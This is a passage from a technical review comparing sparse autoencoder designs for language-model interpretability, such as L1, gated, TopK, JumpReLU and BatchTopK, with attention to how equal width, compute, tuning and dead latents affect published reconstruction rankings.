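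Tests on real SAEs at least partly support this. Gao and colleagues found that training an L1 SAE with a weak penalty and applying TopK or a threshold at evaluation is sometimes better than training with the stronger penalty that would give a similar L0 directly. Google DeepMind had reached a similar conclusion by replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit. With 20 active latents at evaluation, a decoder trained with roughly 100 did better than an SAE trained for 20. The team then tested the SAE's own encoder, keeping only its $k$ largest activations, and says this supports a similar conclusion, but gives no figures for this second test.

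Reducing L0 after training can help an L1 SAE, but a TopK SAE run below its trained $k$ tends to do worse than one trained for the lower value. Training an L1 SAE with a weak penalty causes less shrinkage and, the recoding experiments suggest, produces a better dictionary. These benefits can outweigh the mismatch between training and evaluation. TopK has no penalty to weaken, so it has less to gain from reducing L0 after training.

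In a toy experiment in *Sparse but Wrong*, starting with too many active latents also worked better than starting with too few, though L0 changed during training, when the weights could still adapt. The data have 50 features, of which 11 are active on average. A BatchTopK SAE that began at an L0 of 20 and moved gradually down to 11 learned the correct features. One that began at 2 and moved up to 11 ended with many wrong ones.

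None of these experiments compares a pruned L1 SAE with a gated one. They support the idea behind Rajamanoharan and colleagues' suggestion, but they don't show how much of the gap pruning would close. A direct test would prune both designs and vary $\lambda$ and the cutoff together, because the best pruned SAE at an L0 of 20 may have had an L0 of 100 before pruning.

### What a study needs to state

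A study has to report which rule selected the latents in training, which rule selected them at evaluation, and the L0 that this second rule produced on the evaluation data. Otherwise readers can't interpret its points on the frontier plot. If a TopK SAE is run at a different $k$ than in training, the study has to give both values of $k$. If the evaluation keeps BatchTopK's batch selection, the study also has to describe the size and makeup of the batches, because they affect which latents are active on each token.

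A researcher who uses a threshold must also choose whether to adjust it on the evaluation text. Adjusting it until L0 equals $k$ again allows a comparison at equal sparsity. Leaving it fixed shows how the SAE would behave for someone who downloads it and runs it on that text, but L0 may then differ between designs, so the comparison needs whole curves or interpolation, as it does for any SAE whose sparsity comes from a penalty.

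## Equal width, equal compute and equal tuning

Two designs can have the same L0 on the same text, each under its own selection rule, while one has a larger dictionary, a longer training run or a learning rate chosen from more candidates. Any of these differences can raise that design's curve even if its activation function is no better.

### What extra width buys

At a fixed L0, a wider dictionary reconstructs better because each token can choose its few directions from a larger stock. (The infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$, perfect and useless, is the extreme case.) In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues therefore call it unfair to compare errors across widths, since a larger $n$ loosens the information bottleneck even when $k$ stays the same. Some arithmetic gives an idea of how much. Specifying which 64 of 131,072 latents are active takes up to

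$$\log_2 \binom{131072}{64} \approx 792 \text{ bits}$$

per token. With 196,608 latents it takes up to 829. L0 is 64 in both cases, so the horizontal axis of a frontier plot misses the extra 37 bits.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4 as a function of the number of latents, $n$, and the number active per token, $k$. Only the first of its two terms depends on $n$. That term is an exponential, and the coefficient of $\ln n$ in its exponent is $-0.017 - 0.042 \ln k$. At $k = 64$ the coefficient is −0.192, so 50% more latents multiply the term by $1.5^{-0.192} = 0.925$ and lower the total normalised MSE from 0.374 to 0.360. Achieving the same improvement without the extra latents would require raising $k$ to about 81.

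| $k$ | Normalised MSE, 131,072 latents | Normalised MSE, 196,608 latents | $k$ that the narrower SAE needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.419 | 0.405 | 39 |
| 64 | 0.374 | 0.360 | 81 |
| 128 | 0.336 | 0.322 | 167 |

So increasing width by 50% improves fidelity as much as increasing the number of active latents by 23% to 31%. This effect is too small to explain the gap on the Gemma-7B residual stream, where the L1 SAE needed more than twice as many active latents as a gated one for the same fidelity. But it could easily reverse the order of two nearly tied designs.

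The formula describes TopK SAEs trained to convergence on one family of language models. An L1 SAE would probably gain less from the same extra width, because Gao and colleagues found that at L0 = 128 the error falls more steeply with width for TopK than for L1. The size of TopK's lead therefore depends on the width, even when both designs have the same one. Larger language models also needed wider SAEs to reach the same error at $k = 32$.

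### The L1 baseline with 50% more latents

A gated SAE's second decoder pass raises the number of matrix multiplications per token from two to three, each of about $nd$ operations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues balance this by giving the L1 baseline $1.5n$ latents, so that both designs cost about $3nd$ per token. (The backward pass scales the same way.)

They could have trained the baseline on more tokens instead, but their loss curves had flattened after just over a billion tokens, and the Gemma-7B runs already used 1.2 billion. Extra width was probably more useful. It is also fairly generous to the baseline, because it matches compute only during training. Once trained, a gated SAE with tied weights needs about as much compute to run as an L1 SAE of the same width, while the wide baseline needs 50% more storage and compute.

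Rajamanoharan and colleagues plot gated SAEs trained on GELU-1L, a one-layer model, against both the wide baseline and a baseline of equal width. The gated curve is higher under both matching rules, and its lead is larger at equal width.

The paper is inconsistent about which design had the wider dictionary. The caption of its first figure gives gated SAEs $2^{17}$ = 131,072 latents and the baselines 50% more, while the appendix on training details gives most baselines $2^{17}$ and gated SAEs $3 \times 2^{16}$ = 196,608. If the appendix were right, gated SAEs would have had 50% more latents as well as 50% more compute per latent, or 2.25 times the compute in all. The results tables match the caption, so the appendix seems to have swapped the two widths. Every gated row for Gemma-7B has a width of 131,072 and every L1 row has 196,608. Some Pythia-2.8B runs use smaller dictionaries, but L1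 still has 50% more latents, with 49,152 against 32,768 for gated SAEs.

Those smaller dictionaries also allow a harsher test than intended. For attention outputs at layer 16 of Pythia-2.8B, an L1 SAE with 196,608 latents and a gated SAE with 32,768 both have an L0 of exactly 20.8. The L1 SAE recovers 72.1% of the loss, while the gated SAE recovers 81.8% with a sixth of the latents, so a shortage of width in the baseline doesn't explain the gap at this site.

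### When the matching rule decides the ranking

The choice between equal width and equal compute can also reverse a result. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, split a TopK SAE into $N$ smaller ones, called experts. A small trainable router sends each activation vector to a single expert, so the other experts' weights take no part in the computation. The cost of a training step, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the batch size. If the experts have $n$ latents in total, the active parameters are

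$$\underbrace{2nd}_{\text{TopK}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{2nd}{N} + Nd}_{\text{Switch}},$$

where $Nd$ is the router's share.

"Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders" compares Switch and TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small at equal compute and at equal width. The ordinary SAEs had 24,576 latents each in both comparisons. For equal compute, every expert also had 24,576 latents, so a Switch SAE with eight experts had 196,608 in total. For equal width, the experts shared 24,576 latents between them. Switch SAEs reconstructed better than TopK at equal compute and worse at equal width. The equal-compute result is the relevant one for someone with a fixed training budget, while someone who has to read through the latents afterwards may care more about the equal-width result.

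The equal-compute comparison doesn't fully equalize compute, because its gated SAEs have the same width as the L1 and TopK ones and so, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues' accounting, used 50% more training compute. Mudide and colleagues also slightly overstate the savings in the equal-width comparison. They treat the router's compute as negligible and report up to 128 times fewer FLOPs. With 128 experts, each expert has 192 latents and $384d$ active parameters, and the router adds $128d$. The total is $512d$, compared with $49{,}152d$ for TopK, a factor of 96.

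Training compute also depends on the software. The FLOP formula assumes that every multiplication is dense, but Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips the zeros in a TopK SAE's activations. Only the encoder's forward pass remains dense, which in theory cuts compute by up to a factor of six. A TopK SAE trained this way could be far wider than a densely trained L1 SAE that uses the same compute. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the exact search for the $k$ largest pre-activations with a much faster approximate search, after checking that the results were similar.

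The matching rule also changed between the gated and JumpReLU papers. In the JumpReLU paper, all the designs have about 131,000 latents, although a gated training step takes more compute than a JumpReLU one. The JumpReLU SAEs would have been 50% wider under the gated paper's rule. Both choices favour the rival design, which makes the results more convincing. However, the L1-to-gated gap in the first paper and the gated-to-JumpReLU gap in the second can't be combined into a single ranking at either equal width or equal compute.

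### Training to convergence or for a fixed number of tokens

Wider SAEs also need more training tokens to converge. Gao and colleagues estimate that the number of tokens grows as about $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 Small and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of latents. If the same held for L1 SAEs, the gated paper's wide baselines would need 28% to 30% more tokens than the gated SAEs. Both trained for the same number of steps, so the baselines may not have gained the full benefit of their extra latents.

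The exponent of 0.6 implies that the Switch SAE, which has eight times as many latents as the TopK SAE, needs about 3.5 times as many training tokens. But Mudide and colleagues trained every SAE in their frontier comparison on about 820 million tokens. Their loss also encourages the router to share tokens evenly among the eight experts, so each expert learned from only about 100 million. More training would probably help the Switch SAE more than the TopK SAE, in which case the Switch SAE's lead at equal compute is an underestimate.

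Stopping at a fixed compute budget favours designs that learn quickly, while training to convergence hides how much compute each design needs. The stopping rule also affects which settings are best. Gao and colleagues found that the best learning rate for a converged SAE is about four times smaller than for one trained on a limited compute budget. Batch size had a substantial effect on the result under a limited budget but very little at convergence. A short training run therefore makes a comparison more sensitive to tuning, and two designs trained at the same learning rate may be at different distances from their best settings.

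### Counting only the latents that work

In a dense implementation, dead latents take as much compute to train as live ones but add nothing to the reconstruction, so a dictionary's nominal width can be very misleading. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained an L1 SAE with 49,152 latents on the residual stream at layer 16 of Pythia-2.8B. About 33,600 of the latents (68%) were alive, and the SAE recovered 95.6% of the loss at an L0 of 42.7. Another L1 SAE with four times as many latents had only about 2,100 alive (1.06%), and it recovered 84.1% of the loss at an L0 of 49.1.

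The same tables show how much of the baselines' extra width survived. These are pairs of runs from four sites:

| Site | Design | L0 | Nominal width | Live latents | Delta LM loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B residual, layer 6 | L1 | 25.4 | 196,608 | 76,000 | 0.285 |
| | Gated | 14.3 | 131,072 | 129,000 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-7B residual, layer 20 | L1 | 27.8 | 196,608 | 174,000 | 0.486 |
| | Gated | 28.0 | 131,072 | 129,000 | 0.251 |
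| Gemma-7B attention, layer 6 | L1 | 15.4 | 196,608 | 190,000 | 0.056 |
| | Gated | 16.4 | 131,072 | 125,000 | 0.027 |
| Pythia-2.8B attention, layer 16 | L1 | 20.8 | 196,608 | 137,000 | 0.0097 |
| | Gated | 20.8 | 32,768 | 30,000 | 0.0063 |

At the first site, the L1 SAE has 50% more latents than the gated SAE but 41% fewer working ones, so the compensation failed. Its delta LM loss is more than three times the gated SAE's, even though it uses more active latents. At the other three sites, the L1 SAE does have more working latents, but its delta LM loss is still 1.5 to 2.1 times the gated SAE's. Four pairs are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that dead latents widen the gap at some sites and that much of the gap remains without them.

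Nominal width is the right thing to hold equal for anyone paying for the training run, because a design's tendency to kill its latents is a real drawback for them. Live width is more informative for finding out whether the activation function and loss are better in themselves. The number of live latents also depends on how long a latent must be inactive to count as dead. The gated paper's plot of live latents covers the last million tokens, while Gao and colleagues call a latent dead after ten million tokens without an activation. A latent that activates at random on one token in three million has a 72% chance of not activating in a million tokens and a 4% chance of not activating in ten million.

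### Remedies for dead latents

Researchers comparing these designs can hardly apply the same remedy to all of them, because some remedies are part of one design's training loss or were developed with that design.

Bricken and colleagues' L1 recipe uses resampling, which periodically reinitialises latents that activate extremely rarely. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used resampling for both L1 and gated SAEs. After each resampling, they cut the learning rate to a tenth and raised it back over the next 1,000 steps. They report that resampling increases both L0 and loss recovered, so runs move on the plot during training, which makes sweeps difficult. They also found few patterns in which of the runs ended up with many dead latents.

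TopK SAEs are usually trained with Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss, AuxK, which is applied at every training step and adds about 10% to the compute. Initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder also helps, and it substantially lowered reconstruction error in an ablation on GPT-2 Small. This initialisation isn't specific to TopK, so a study that uses it for only one design adds a second difference between the curves.

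In Gao and colleagues' comparison, dead latents don't seem to explain TopK's lead. Their L1 and gated baselines generally had about as few dead latents as the TopK SAEs, or fewer. According to their appendix, all designs also had the same initial encoder directions and differed only in how the initial magnitudes were treated. This makes their L1-to-TopK gap easier to attribute to the design than the gated paper's gap at layer 6 of Gemma-7B.

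### How many settings each design got

Gao and colleagues list the settings they tried for the baselines on GPT-2 Small:

| | L1 | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity coefficients | 5 | 5 |
| Learning rates | 4, from 0.00005 to 0.0004 | 3, from 0.000025 to 0.0001 |
| Resampling intervals | 2 | not varied |
| Training | 8 epochs of 6.4 billion tokens | 6 epochs of 6.4 billion tokens |

Changing the sparsity coefficient mostly moves an SAE along its curve, so tuning is better measured by the number of settings tried at each coefficient. If the sweep covered every combination, L1 had eight settings per coefficient and gated had three. The L1 SAEs also trained on a third more tokens. For TopK, Gao and colleagues swept learning rates on small SAEs and extrapolated the trend to larger ones. L1 did worst despite its large search, so its result is hard to blame on undertuning. The gated SAEs are more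 likely to have been undertuned, and they came close enough to TopK that a finer search might have put them ahead.

A list like this leaves out the work done on the new method before the comparison began. Gao and colleagues experimented with the auxiliary loss, initialisation, optimiser and weight averaging while developing their TopK recipe, then trained the baselines in much the same framework, with batches of 131,072 tokens. Earlier work on L1 and gated SAEs typically used 2,048 or 4,096. Gao and colleagues found that batch size matters little at convergence if the other settings are right, but an L1 recipe developed with small batches may still need more adjustment than a TopK recipe developed with large ones.

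Unusually, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the learning rate that best suited the L1 baseline on GELU-1L, 0.0003, and used it for the gated SAEs there and in all their other experiments. On Gemma-7B they tried two rates for the baseline, 0.00075 and 0.001, and did not search further because the frontier looked about the same with either. They estimate that their preliminary experiments took twice as much compute as those in the paper. Presumably most of that compute went into developing the gated design, which a table of final settings would not show.

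Training settings can matter more than the choice of design, at least for a single run. On the layer 20 residual stream, the L1 run with only 3% of its latents alive falls about 6 points below the L1 frontier at the same L0, while the gated frontier is only 1.8 points above the L1 frontier. That run had a learning rate of 0.001. At 0.00075, with the same $\lambda$, 36% of the latents survived. But at layer 13, with $\lambda = 0.00005$, the higher learning rate did better, with 65% of the latents alive against 26% at the lower rate. With only one learning rate per design, the comparison would have depended heavily on chance. Trying several and keeping the best reduces that risk, provided that each design gets a similar number of tries.

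### Which L1 recipe counts as the baseline

The L1 baseline improved in April 2024, when Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published an update to their training method. Besides weighting the penalty by decoder norms, they raised the sparsity coefficient gradually over the first 5% of training and initialized the encoder parallel to the decoder. These changes don't alter the L1 SAE's activation function, and the recipe can't be identified from the trained SAE. But a new design that narrowly beats the 2023 recipe might not beat the 2024 one.

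Papers from that year don't all use the same recipe. Gao and colleagues used resampling and decoder columns of length one for their baselines on GPT-2 Small, then switched to the gradual increase in $\lambda$ and the new penalty for GPT-4. Their two sets of results differ in both the baseline and the language model. The gated paper, which also appeared in April, used the older recipe with resampling. Mudide and colleagues cite the April update for their L1 SAE in one section and the 2023 work in another, so it isn't clear which they followed.

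The new reparameterised penalty also works for gated SAEs. For the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained gated SAEs both with the original L1 penalty and resampling, and with the new penalty, which made resampling unnecessary. This is a good way to handle a baseline that has improved, because readers can see whether the new design beats the better version of the old one. Training L1 SAEs with both recipes on the same activations would show how much of the gap in the early papers is due to the 2023 recipe.

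### When the baseline is the better-tuned design

Researchers have a reason to tune their own method harder than the baseline, since they can keep working on a new design until it wins and then write the paper. This can inflate the published gap even when everyone acts in good faith. Counting the hyperparameter settings listed in an appendix is only a partial check, because it misses the preliminary work.

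A group that has spent its time on the baseline should have the opposite bias when it replicates newer designs. In June 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team compared its standard L1 SAEs with gated and TopK SAEs and reported that it had optimised the two newer designs less. For example, it had not implemented Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss for dead latents. Both newer designs still had clearly lower error at a given L0. Better tuning would presumably have lowered their error further, so undertuned baselines can't explain all of the improvement over L1.

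The replication is much weaker evidence on whether gated or TopK SAEs are better. The team found them similar, but it left the decoder norms free for gated SAEs and not for TopK, and it doesn't say whether it put equal effort into both. It also asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Results that rough can still show a large gap, but they can't reliably rank two designs with similar curves, because a missing auxiliary loss or one better learning rate might be enough to reverse the order.

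## Results of the head-to-head comparisons on reconstruction

In 2024, four papers each introduced a design and placed it at or near the top of a frontier plot. Gated SAEs beat L1 SAEs in April. TopK matched or beat gated SAEs in June, and JumpReLU matched or beat TopK in July. Later that year, BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small and had mixed results against it on Gemma 2 2B. Chaining these claims together ranks the designs, from worst to best, as L1, gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK.

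The 2024 comparisons used different language models, widths and training budgets, so their results may not combine into a single ranking. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained all five designs on the same data, along with p-annealing, which changes the sparsity penalty during training, and a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK, which learns coarse and fine latents in one dictionary. Below 100 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and L1. For the original five designs, this is the 2024 order with TopK and JumpReLU swapped.

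The table lists the settings and outcomes of the main comparisons. "LM loss" stands for either delta LM loss or loss recovered.

| Study | Language model and site | Latents | Training tokens | L0 | Held equal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gated paper (2024) | GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, 28 sites | On Gemma-7B, 131,072 for gated and 196,608 for L1 | 1.2 billion on Gemma-7B | Up to about 200 | Training compute | Gated above L1 at every site on LM loss |
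| Anthropic (June 2024) | Not stated for the main plot | Not stated | Not stated | 20 to 50 in the runs it lists | Not stated | Gated and TopK similar on squared error, both well above L1 |
| *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024 preprint) | GPT-2 Small, layer 8 residual stream; also GPT-4 | On GPT-2 Small, 32,768 for squared error and 131,072 for LM loss | To convergence | Tens to hundreds | Width | TopK level with gated on squared error, ahead on LM loss; both above L1 |
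| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, JumpReLU paper (2024) | Gemma 2 9B, three sites at each of layers 9, 20 and 31 | 131,072 | 8 billion | About 20 to 150 | Width, tokens, learning rate | JumpReLU level with TopK or slightly ahead, and above gated |
| Bussmann and colleagues (2024) | GPT-2 Small layer 8 and Gemma 2 2B layer 12, residual stream | 3,072 to 24,576 on GPT-2 Small, 16,384 on Gemma | 1 billion | 16, 32, 64 | Width, tokens, approximate L0 | BatchTopK above TopK; above JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small, mixed on Gemma |
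| Mudide and colleagues (2024) | GPT-2 Small, layer 8 residual stream | 24,576 | 820 million | 8 to 128 | Width, tokens | TopK above L1 and, for the most part, above gated |
| Karvonen and colleagues (2025) | Gemma 2 2B layer 12 and Pythia-160M layer 8, residual stream | About 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 | 500 million | 20 to 1,000 | Width, data, learning rate | BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing, L1 below an L0 of 100 |

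The newest language models in the table are the Gemma 2 models from 2024, so the rankings may not hold on current models. Newer comparisons don't always rank dictionaries by reconstruction. For example, the 2026 OthelloGPT study matched its dictionaries on L0 but ranked them by how well they exposed illegal moves.

### L1 against designs with a threshold

Five of the seven studies include an L1 SAE. In all five, it reconstructs less accurately than designs that choose their active latents with a gate, a threshold or a ranking.

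The gated paper has the broadest comparison. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs on the MLP neurons of GELU-1L, and on the MLP output, attention output and residual stream at five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. Gated SAEs had a higher sparsity–fidelity curve than L1 SAEs at all 28 sites. At many sites, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for the same loss recovered, even though the L1 SAEs had 50% wider dictionaries. The advantage narrows when many latents are active and both designs approach perfect recovery.

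Two other laboratories confirmed the result within about two months. In OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, gated and TopK SAEs both did much better than L1 SAEs on GPT-2 Small, and TopK's lead over L1 grew with width. Anthropic found the same large improvement with both newer designs. Its replication is probably the most convincing of the early ones, because its team had tuned L1 more than the newer designs.

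These studies left open whether a better L1 recipe would have caught up. SAEBench helps answer this because it cites Anthropic's improved method of April 2024 as the source of its L1 design. That design still had the lowest loss recovered at low L0, and it stayed behind at L0s of 100 to 500, where most of the other designs scored about the same. SAEBench is also the only study in the table that compares L1 directly with JumpReLU. The JumpReLU paper has no L1 baseline, so anyone who cites it for a gain over L1 is combining its result with another paper's.

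P-annealing was the other design that lagged at those higher L0s. It changes the training loss, whereas gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs all have an explicit step that decides which latents are active. Its weaker reconstruction suggests that a better penalty can't fully make up for the lack of that step. A better penalty can still help, though. P-annealing reconstructed better than L1, and Anthropic reported in February 2024 that replacing the L1 penalty with a tanh function improved the trade-off between L0 and squared error.

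One of Anthropic's tables gives a hint about where an L1 SAE's active latents go. Anthropic counted how many latents in four runs were active on more than one token in 100, and on more than one token in 1,000:

| Run | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| TopK, $k=20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
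| TopK, $k=50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |

L0 is the sum of all the latents' activation frequencies, which puts a limit on what the frequent latents can contribute. Take the L1 run. Even if its 13 most frequent latents were active on every token, and the other 347 on one token in 100, they would supply only

$$13 \times 1 + 347 \times 0.01 \approx 16.5$$

active latents per token. The other 21.5 or more must come from latents that are each active on at most one token in 1,000, and it takes at least 21,500 of those to add up to that much. So more than half of this SAE's L0 comes from a very large number of rarely active latents.

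That is what one would expect if stray activations inflate the L1 count. It doesn't prove it, because a latent for a rare word should also be rare, and the runs may differ in width. (The same sum gives no useful limit for the gated run, since its 4,998 latents could account for all of its L0 or for a small part of it.)

The L1 SAE's reconstruction gap appears on one-layer models and on models with billions of parameters. It appears in both squared error and LM loss, and in comparisons matched by width and by compute. Correcting the L1 SAE's shrinkage after training closes only part of the gap.

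### How SAEBench trained its autoencoders

The gaps among gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU are much smaller, and the studies describe them with words such as "comparable", "similar" and "mild". When the gaps are this small, the details of SAEBench matter, because it is the only one of the seven studies that includes all four designs.

Karvonen and colleagues aimed for six sparsity levels for each design, width and language model: 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 active latents. They could set these directly for TopK and BatchTopK, and accepted some error for the other designs. Seven designs, three widths, two language models and six targets make 252 SAEs. They report over 200, so they can't have repeated many runs, and the ranking below 100 active latents is based on about three SAEs per design at each width in each language model.

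Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, in the same order, with batches of 2,048 tokens and a learning rate of 0.0003. The researchers scaled the activations to a mean squared length of one. This shared setup removes many of the confounders that make the 2024 papers hard to combine. It doesn't equalise tuning or compute, because one learning rate can suit some designs better than others, and a gated SAE needs more compute per training step than the others at the same width.

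SAEBench's training runs are also short, at 0.5 billion tokens for every width. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small at widths from 2,048 to 65,536 needed between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens to converge, depending on width and learning rate. These token counts aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI typically used batches 64 times as large and so took far fewer steps per token. Karvonen and colleagues also tracked scores during training for TopK and L1 SAEs with about 16,000 latents. On many measures, the SAEs reached most of their final score by 50 million tokens and then improved slowly, though even slow improvement can matter when the designs are this close.

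Above 100 active latents, the better designs are hard to tell apart by loss recovered, because scores near 100% look almost level even when one SAE raises the language model's loss twice as much as another. The finding that most designs perform comparably between 100 and 500 active latents might therefore partly reflect the scale of loss recovered. A plot of delta LM loss on a logarithmic axis would show whether the ratio between the designs' loss increases also shrinks.

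The ranking seems to hold for more than one width and language model. Karvonen and colleagues mainly discuss the widest SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, but they saw similar trends at smaller widths, where the designs differed less. Reconstruction trends were also consistent between Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M.

### Gated against TopK

None of the seven studies reports gated SAEs ahead of TopK. Some report TopK ahead and others report a tie, and the choice of fidelity measure explains much of the difference.

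Gao and colleagues found that the two designs had comparable squared error on GPT-2 Small, and Anthropic also found their squared error similar. TopK did better on LM loss in both OpenAI's comparison and SAEBench.

OpenAI's two plots also differ in width. The squared-error comparison used 32,768 latents and the LM-loss comparison used 131,072, so TopK might have pulled ahead in the second because of the extra width. Another plot in the same paper holds L0 at 128, varies the width, and sets each SAE's delta LM loss against its normalised MSE. For a given squared error, TopK SAEs raised the language model's loss less than the other designs did, so switching from squared error to LM loss would favour TopK at any fixed width in that range.

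It is unclear why TopK's remaining errors should do less damage. Squared error weights errors equally in every direction, but the language model's later layers are sensitive to some directions and barely affected by others, so two SAEs with the same squared error can have different effects on the model. However, neither design trains on the language model's loss, so there is no obvious reason for this to favor TopK.

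The Switch SAE benchmark doesn't fit this pattern. Mudide and colleagues found that Switch SAEs were mostly better than gated ones on both squared error and loss recovered. Switch SAEs trail TopK at equal width, so TopK must also have been better than gated wherever Switch was. The language model can't explain the discrepancy, because the activations came from the same layer of GPT-2 Small that OpenAI used. The L0 ranges also overlap.

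Training is the more likely explanation. Training runs in the Switch benchmark stopped at 0.82 billion tokens, near the low end of what OpenAI's TopK SAEs needed to converge on GPT-2 Small. If gated SAEs learn more slowly, such a short run would put them at a disadvantage. Mudide and colleagues also took many of their training methods from OpenAI's TopK work, and these may have suited TopK SAEs better than gated ones. Their comparison can't separate these two possibilities.

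The JumpReLU paper offers indirect evidence on gated versus TopK. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU was consistently better than gated but only sometimes better than TopK, and then only slightly. If gated and TopK had tied everywhere, JumpReLU should have beaten both equally often, so TopK probably had some advantage over gated there too, at least on part of the plots.

### TopK against JumpReLU

TopK and JumpReLU ranked differently in 2024 and in SAEBench. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained both on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, and found that JumpReLU was at least as good as TopK and often slightly better. In SAEBench, TopK was better at low L0.

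The choice of measure doesn't explain why the JumpReLU paper and SAEBench get different results. The JumpReLU paper mainly uses delta LM loss and SAEBench uses loss recovered, which at a single site is the same quantity on a different scale. The sparsity levels also overlap, because the JumpReLU paper includes many SAEs with fewer than 100 active latents, the range where SAEBench finds differences between the designs. Both studies compare whole curves, so the disagreement doesn't come from matching individual SAEs badly.

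The language models are a more promising explanation, since one study's has 9 billion parameters and the other's has 2 billion. However, Bussmann and colleagues trained on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the same site SAEBench used, and found that JumpReLU raised the language model's loss less than BatchTopK did at 32 and 64 active latents. BatchTopK beat TopK at every $k$ they tried, so JumpReLU must have beaten TopK at 32 and 64 too. JumpReLU therefore did better than both rivals on LM loss in their study but worse than both in SAEBench, at the same site in the same language model.

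These two studies have surprisingly similar training set-ups:

| | BatchTopK paper | SAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Training steps | about 244,000 | about 244,000 |
| Latents | 16,384 | about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 |
| Training text | OpenWebText | the Pile |

Both studies used OpenWebText, either for training or for measuring fidelity, and both included SAEs with about 16,000 latents. The remaining differences are the batch size, the training text and the code.

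Batch size could affect JumpReLU more than the others. Halving the batch leaves fewer tokens near each threshold, which makes the threshold gradient noisier. TopK avoids this problem because it has no thresholds to train. Neither study tested this explanation, and the reversal could just as well have happened because one group's JumpReLU runs turned out better than the other's.

The original JumpReLU result may also be partly due to tuning. Rajamanoharan and colleagues turned off momentum in the Adam optimiser ($\beta_1 = 0$) after an initial study in which lower momentum improved JumpReLU's curves. They list the same optimiser setting and learning rate (0.00007) for all their SAEs. They describe the improvement from lower momentum as slight, but JumpReLU's lead over TopK was also slight. SAEBench trained JumpReLU at more than four times that learning rate, so each study may have used settings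 that favoured the architecture it ranked best.

The two designs seem to be about equal on reconstruction, with the leader depending on the training run. Rajamanoharan and colleagues claimed only a "mild improvement" for JumpReLU, and they based that claim partly on its training step, which takes less compute because it needs neither an auxiliary loss nor a search for the largest pre-activations.

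### BatchTopK against both

The evidence for BatchTopK over TopK is more consistent. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower squared error and LM loss than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On GPT-2 Small, they also varied the width from 3,072 to 24,576 latents at $k = 32$, and BatchTopK was better at most or all widths. SAEBench also ranks BatchTopK above TopK.

BatchTopK saves latents on the marker that opens each text, but too few to matter much for reconstruction. Suppose every sequence has 128 tokens and the marker needs only one latent. At $k = 32$, BatchTopK saves 31 latents, which gives each of the other 127 tokens about 0.24 more, less than 1% of L0. Any real advantage must come from moving latents between ordinary tokens.

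Whether BatchTopK beats JumpReLU depends on the language model and the measure. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK was better on both measures at 16, 32 and 64 active latents. On Gemma 2 2B, it was better on both only at 16, because the LM-loss curves cross. SAEBench reports that BatchTopK is better on LM loss below 100 active latents, which disagrees with the Gemma result at 32 and 64 for the same unexplained reason as the TopK reversal.

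JumpReLU's training could also explain why it did worse on GPT-2 Small. Bussmann and colleagues used a bandwidth of 0.001 for the threshold gradient on both language models. The JumpReLU paper used that value on activations scaled to a mean squared length of one, and the BatchTopK paper doesn't mention whether its activations were scaled. If they weren't, the window around each threshold could have been too narrow on one or both models. If it was too narrow on GPT-2 Small, the comparison there was between a well-configured BatchTopK and a badly configured JumpReLU.

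### One activation function in three places

The ranking of gated SAEs and SAEs with a learned threshold also appears to reverse between papers. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tested ProLU, which Glen Taggart introduced in 2024. Like JumpReLU, ProLU zeroes every pre-activation below a learned positive threshold and passes the rest through unchanged. On GPT-2 Small, it reconstructed better than L1 but less well than TopK, while gated SAEs matched TopK and so did better than ProLU. In the JumpReLU paper a month later, JumpReLU reconstructed better than gated SAEs.

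In this case the training method is a convincing explanation, because the three encoders are essentially the same. A gated SAE with tied weights computes a JumpReLU function once trained. ProLU trains its threshold with a different substitute gradient from JumpReLU's, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues note in the gated paper that Taggart's loss didn't address the problems of the L1 penalty. JumpReLU's loss instead penalises the number of active latents. Reconstruction fidelity is lowest for ProLU, higher for gated SAEs and highest for JumpReLU.

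(The comparison runs across two papers and two language models, so the distances between the three are unknown. Rajamanoharan and colleagues left ProLU out of the JumpReLU experiments because OpenAI had already found it weaker than gated and TopK.)

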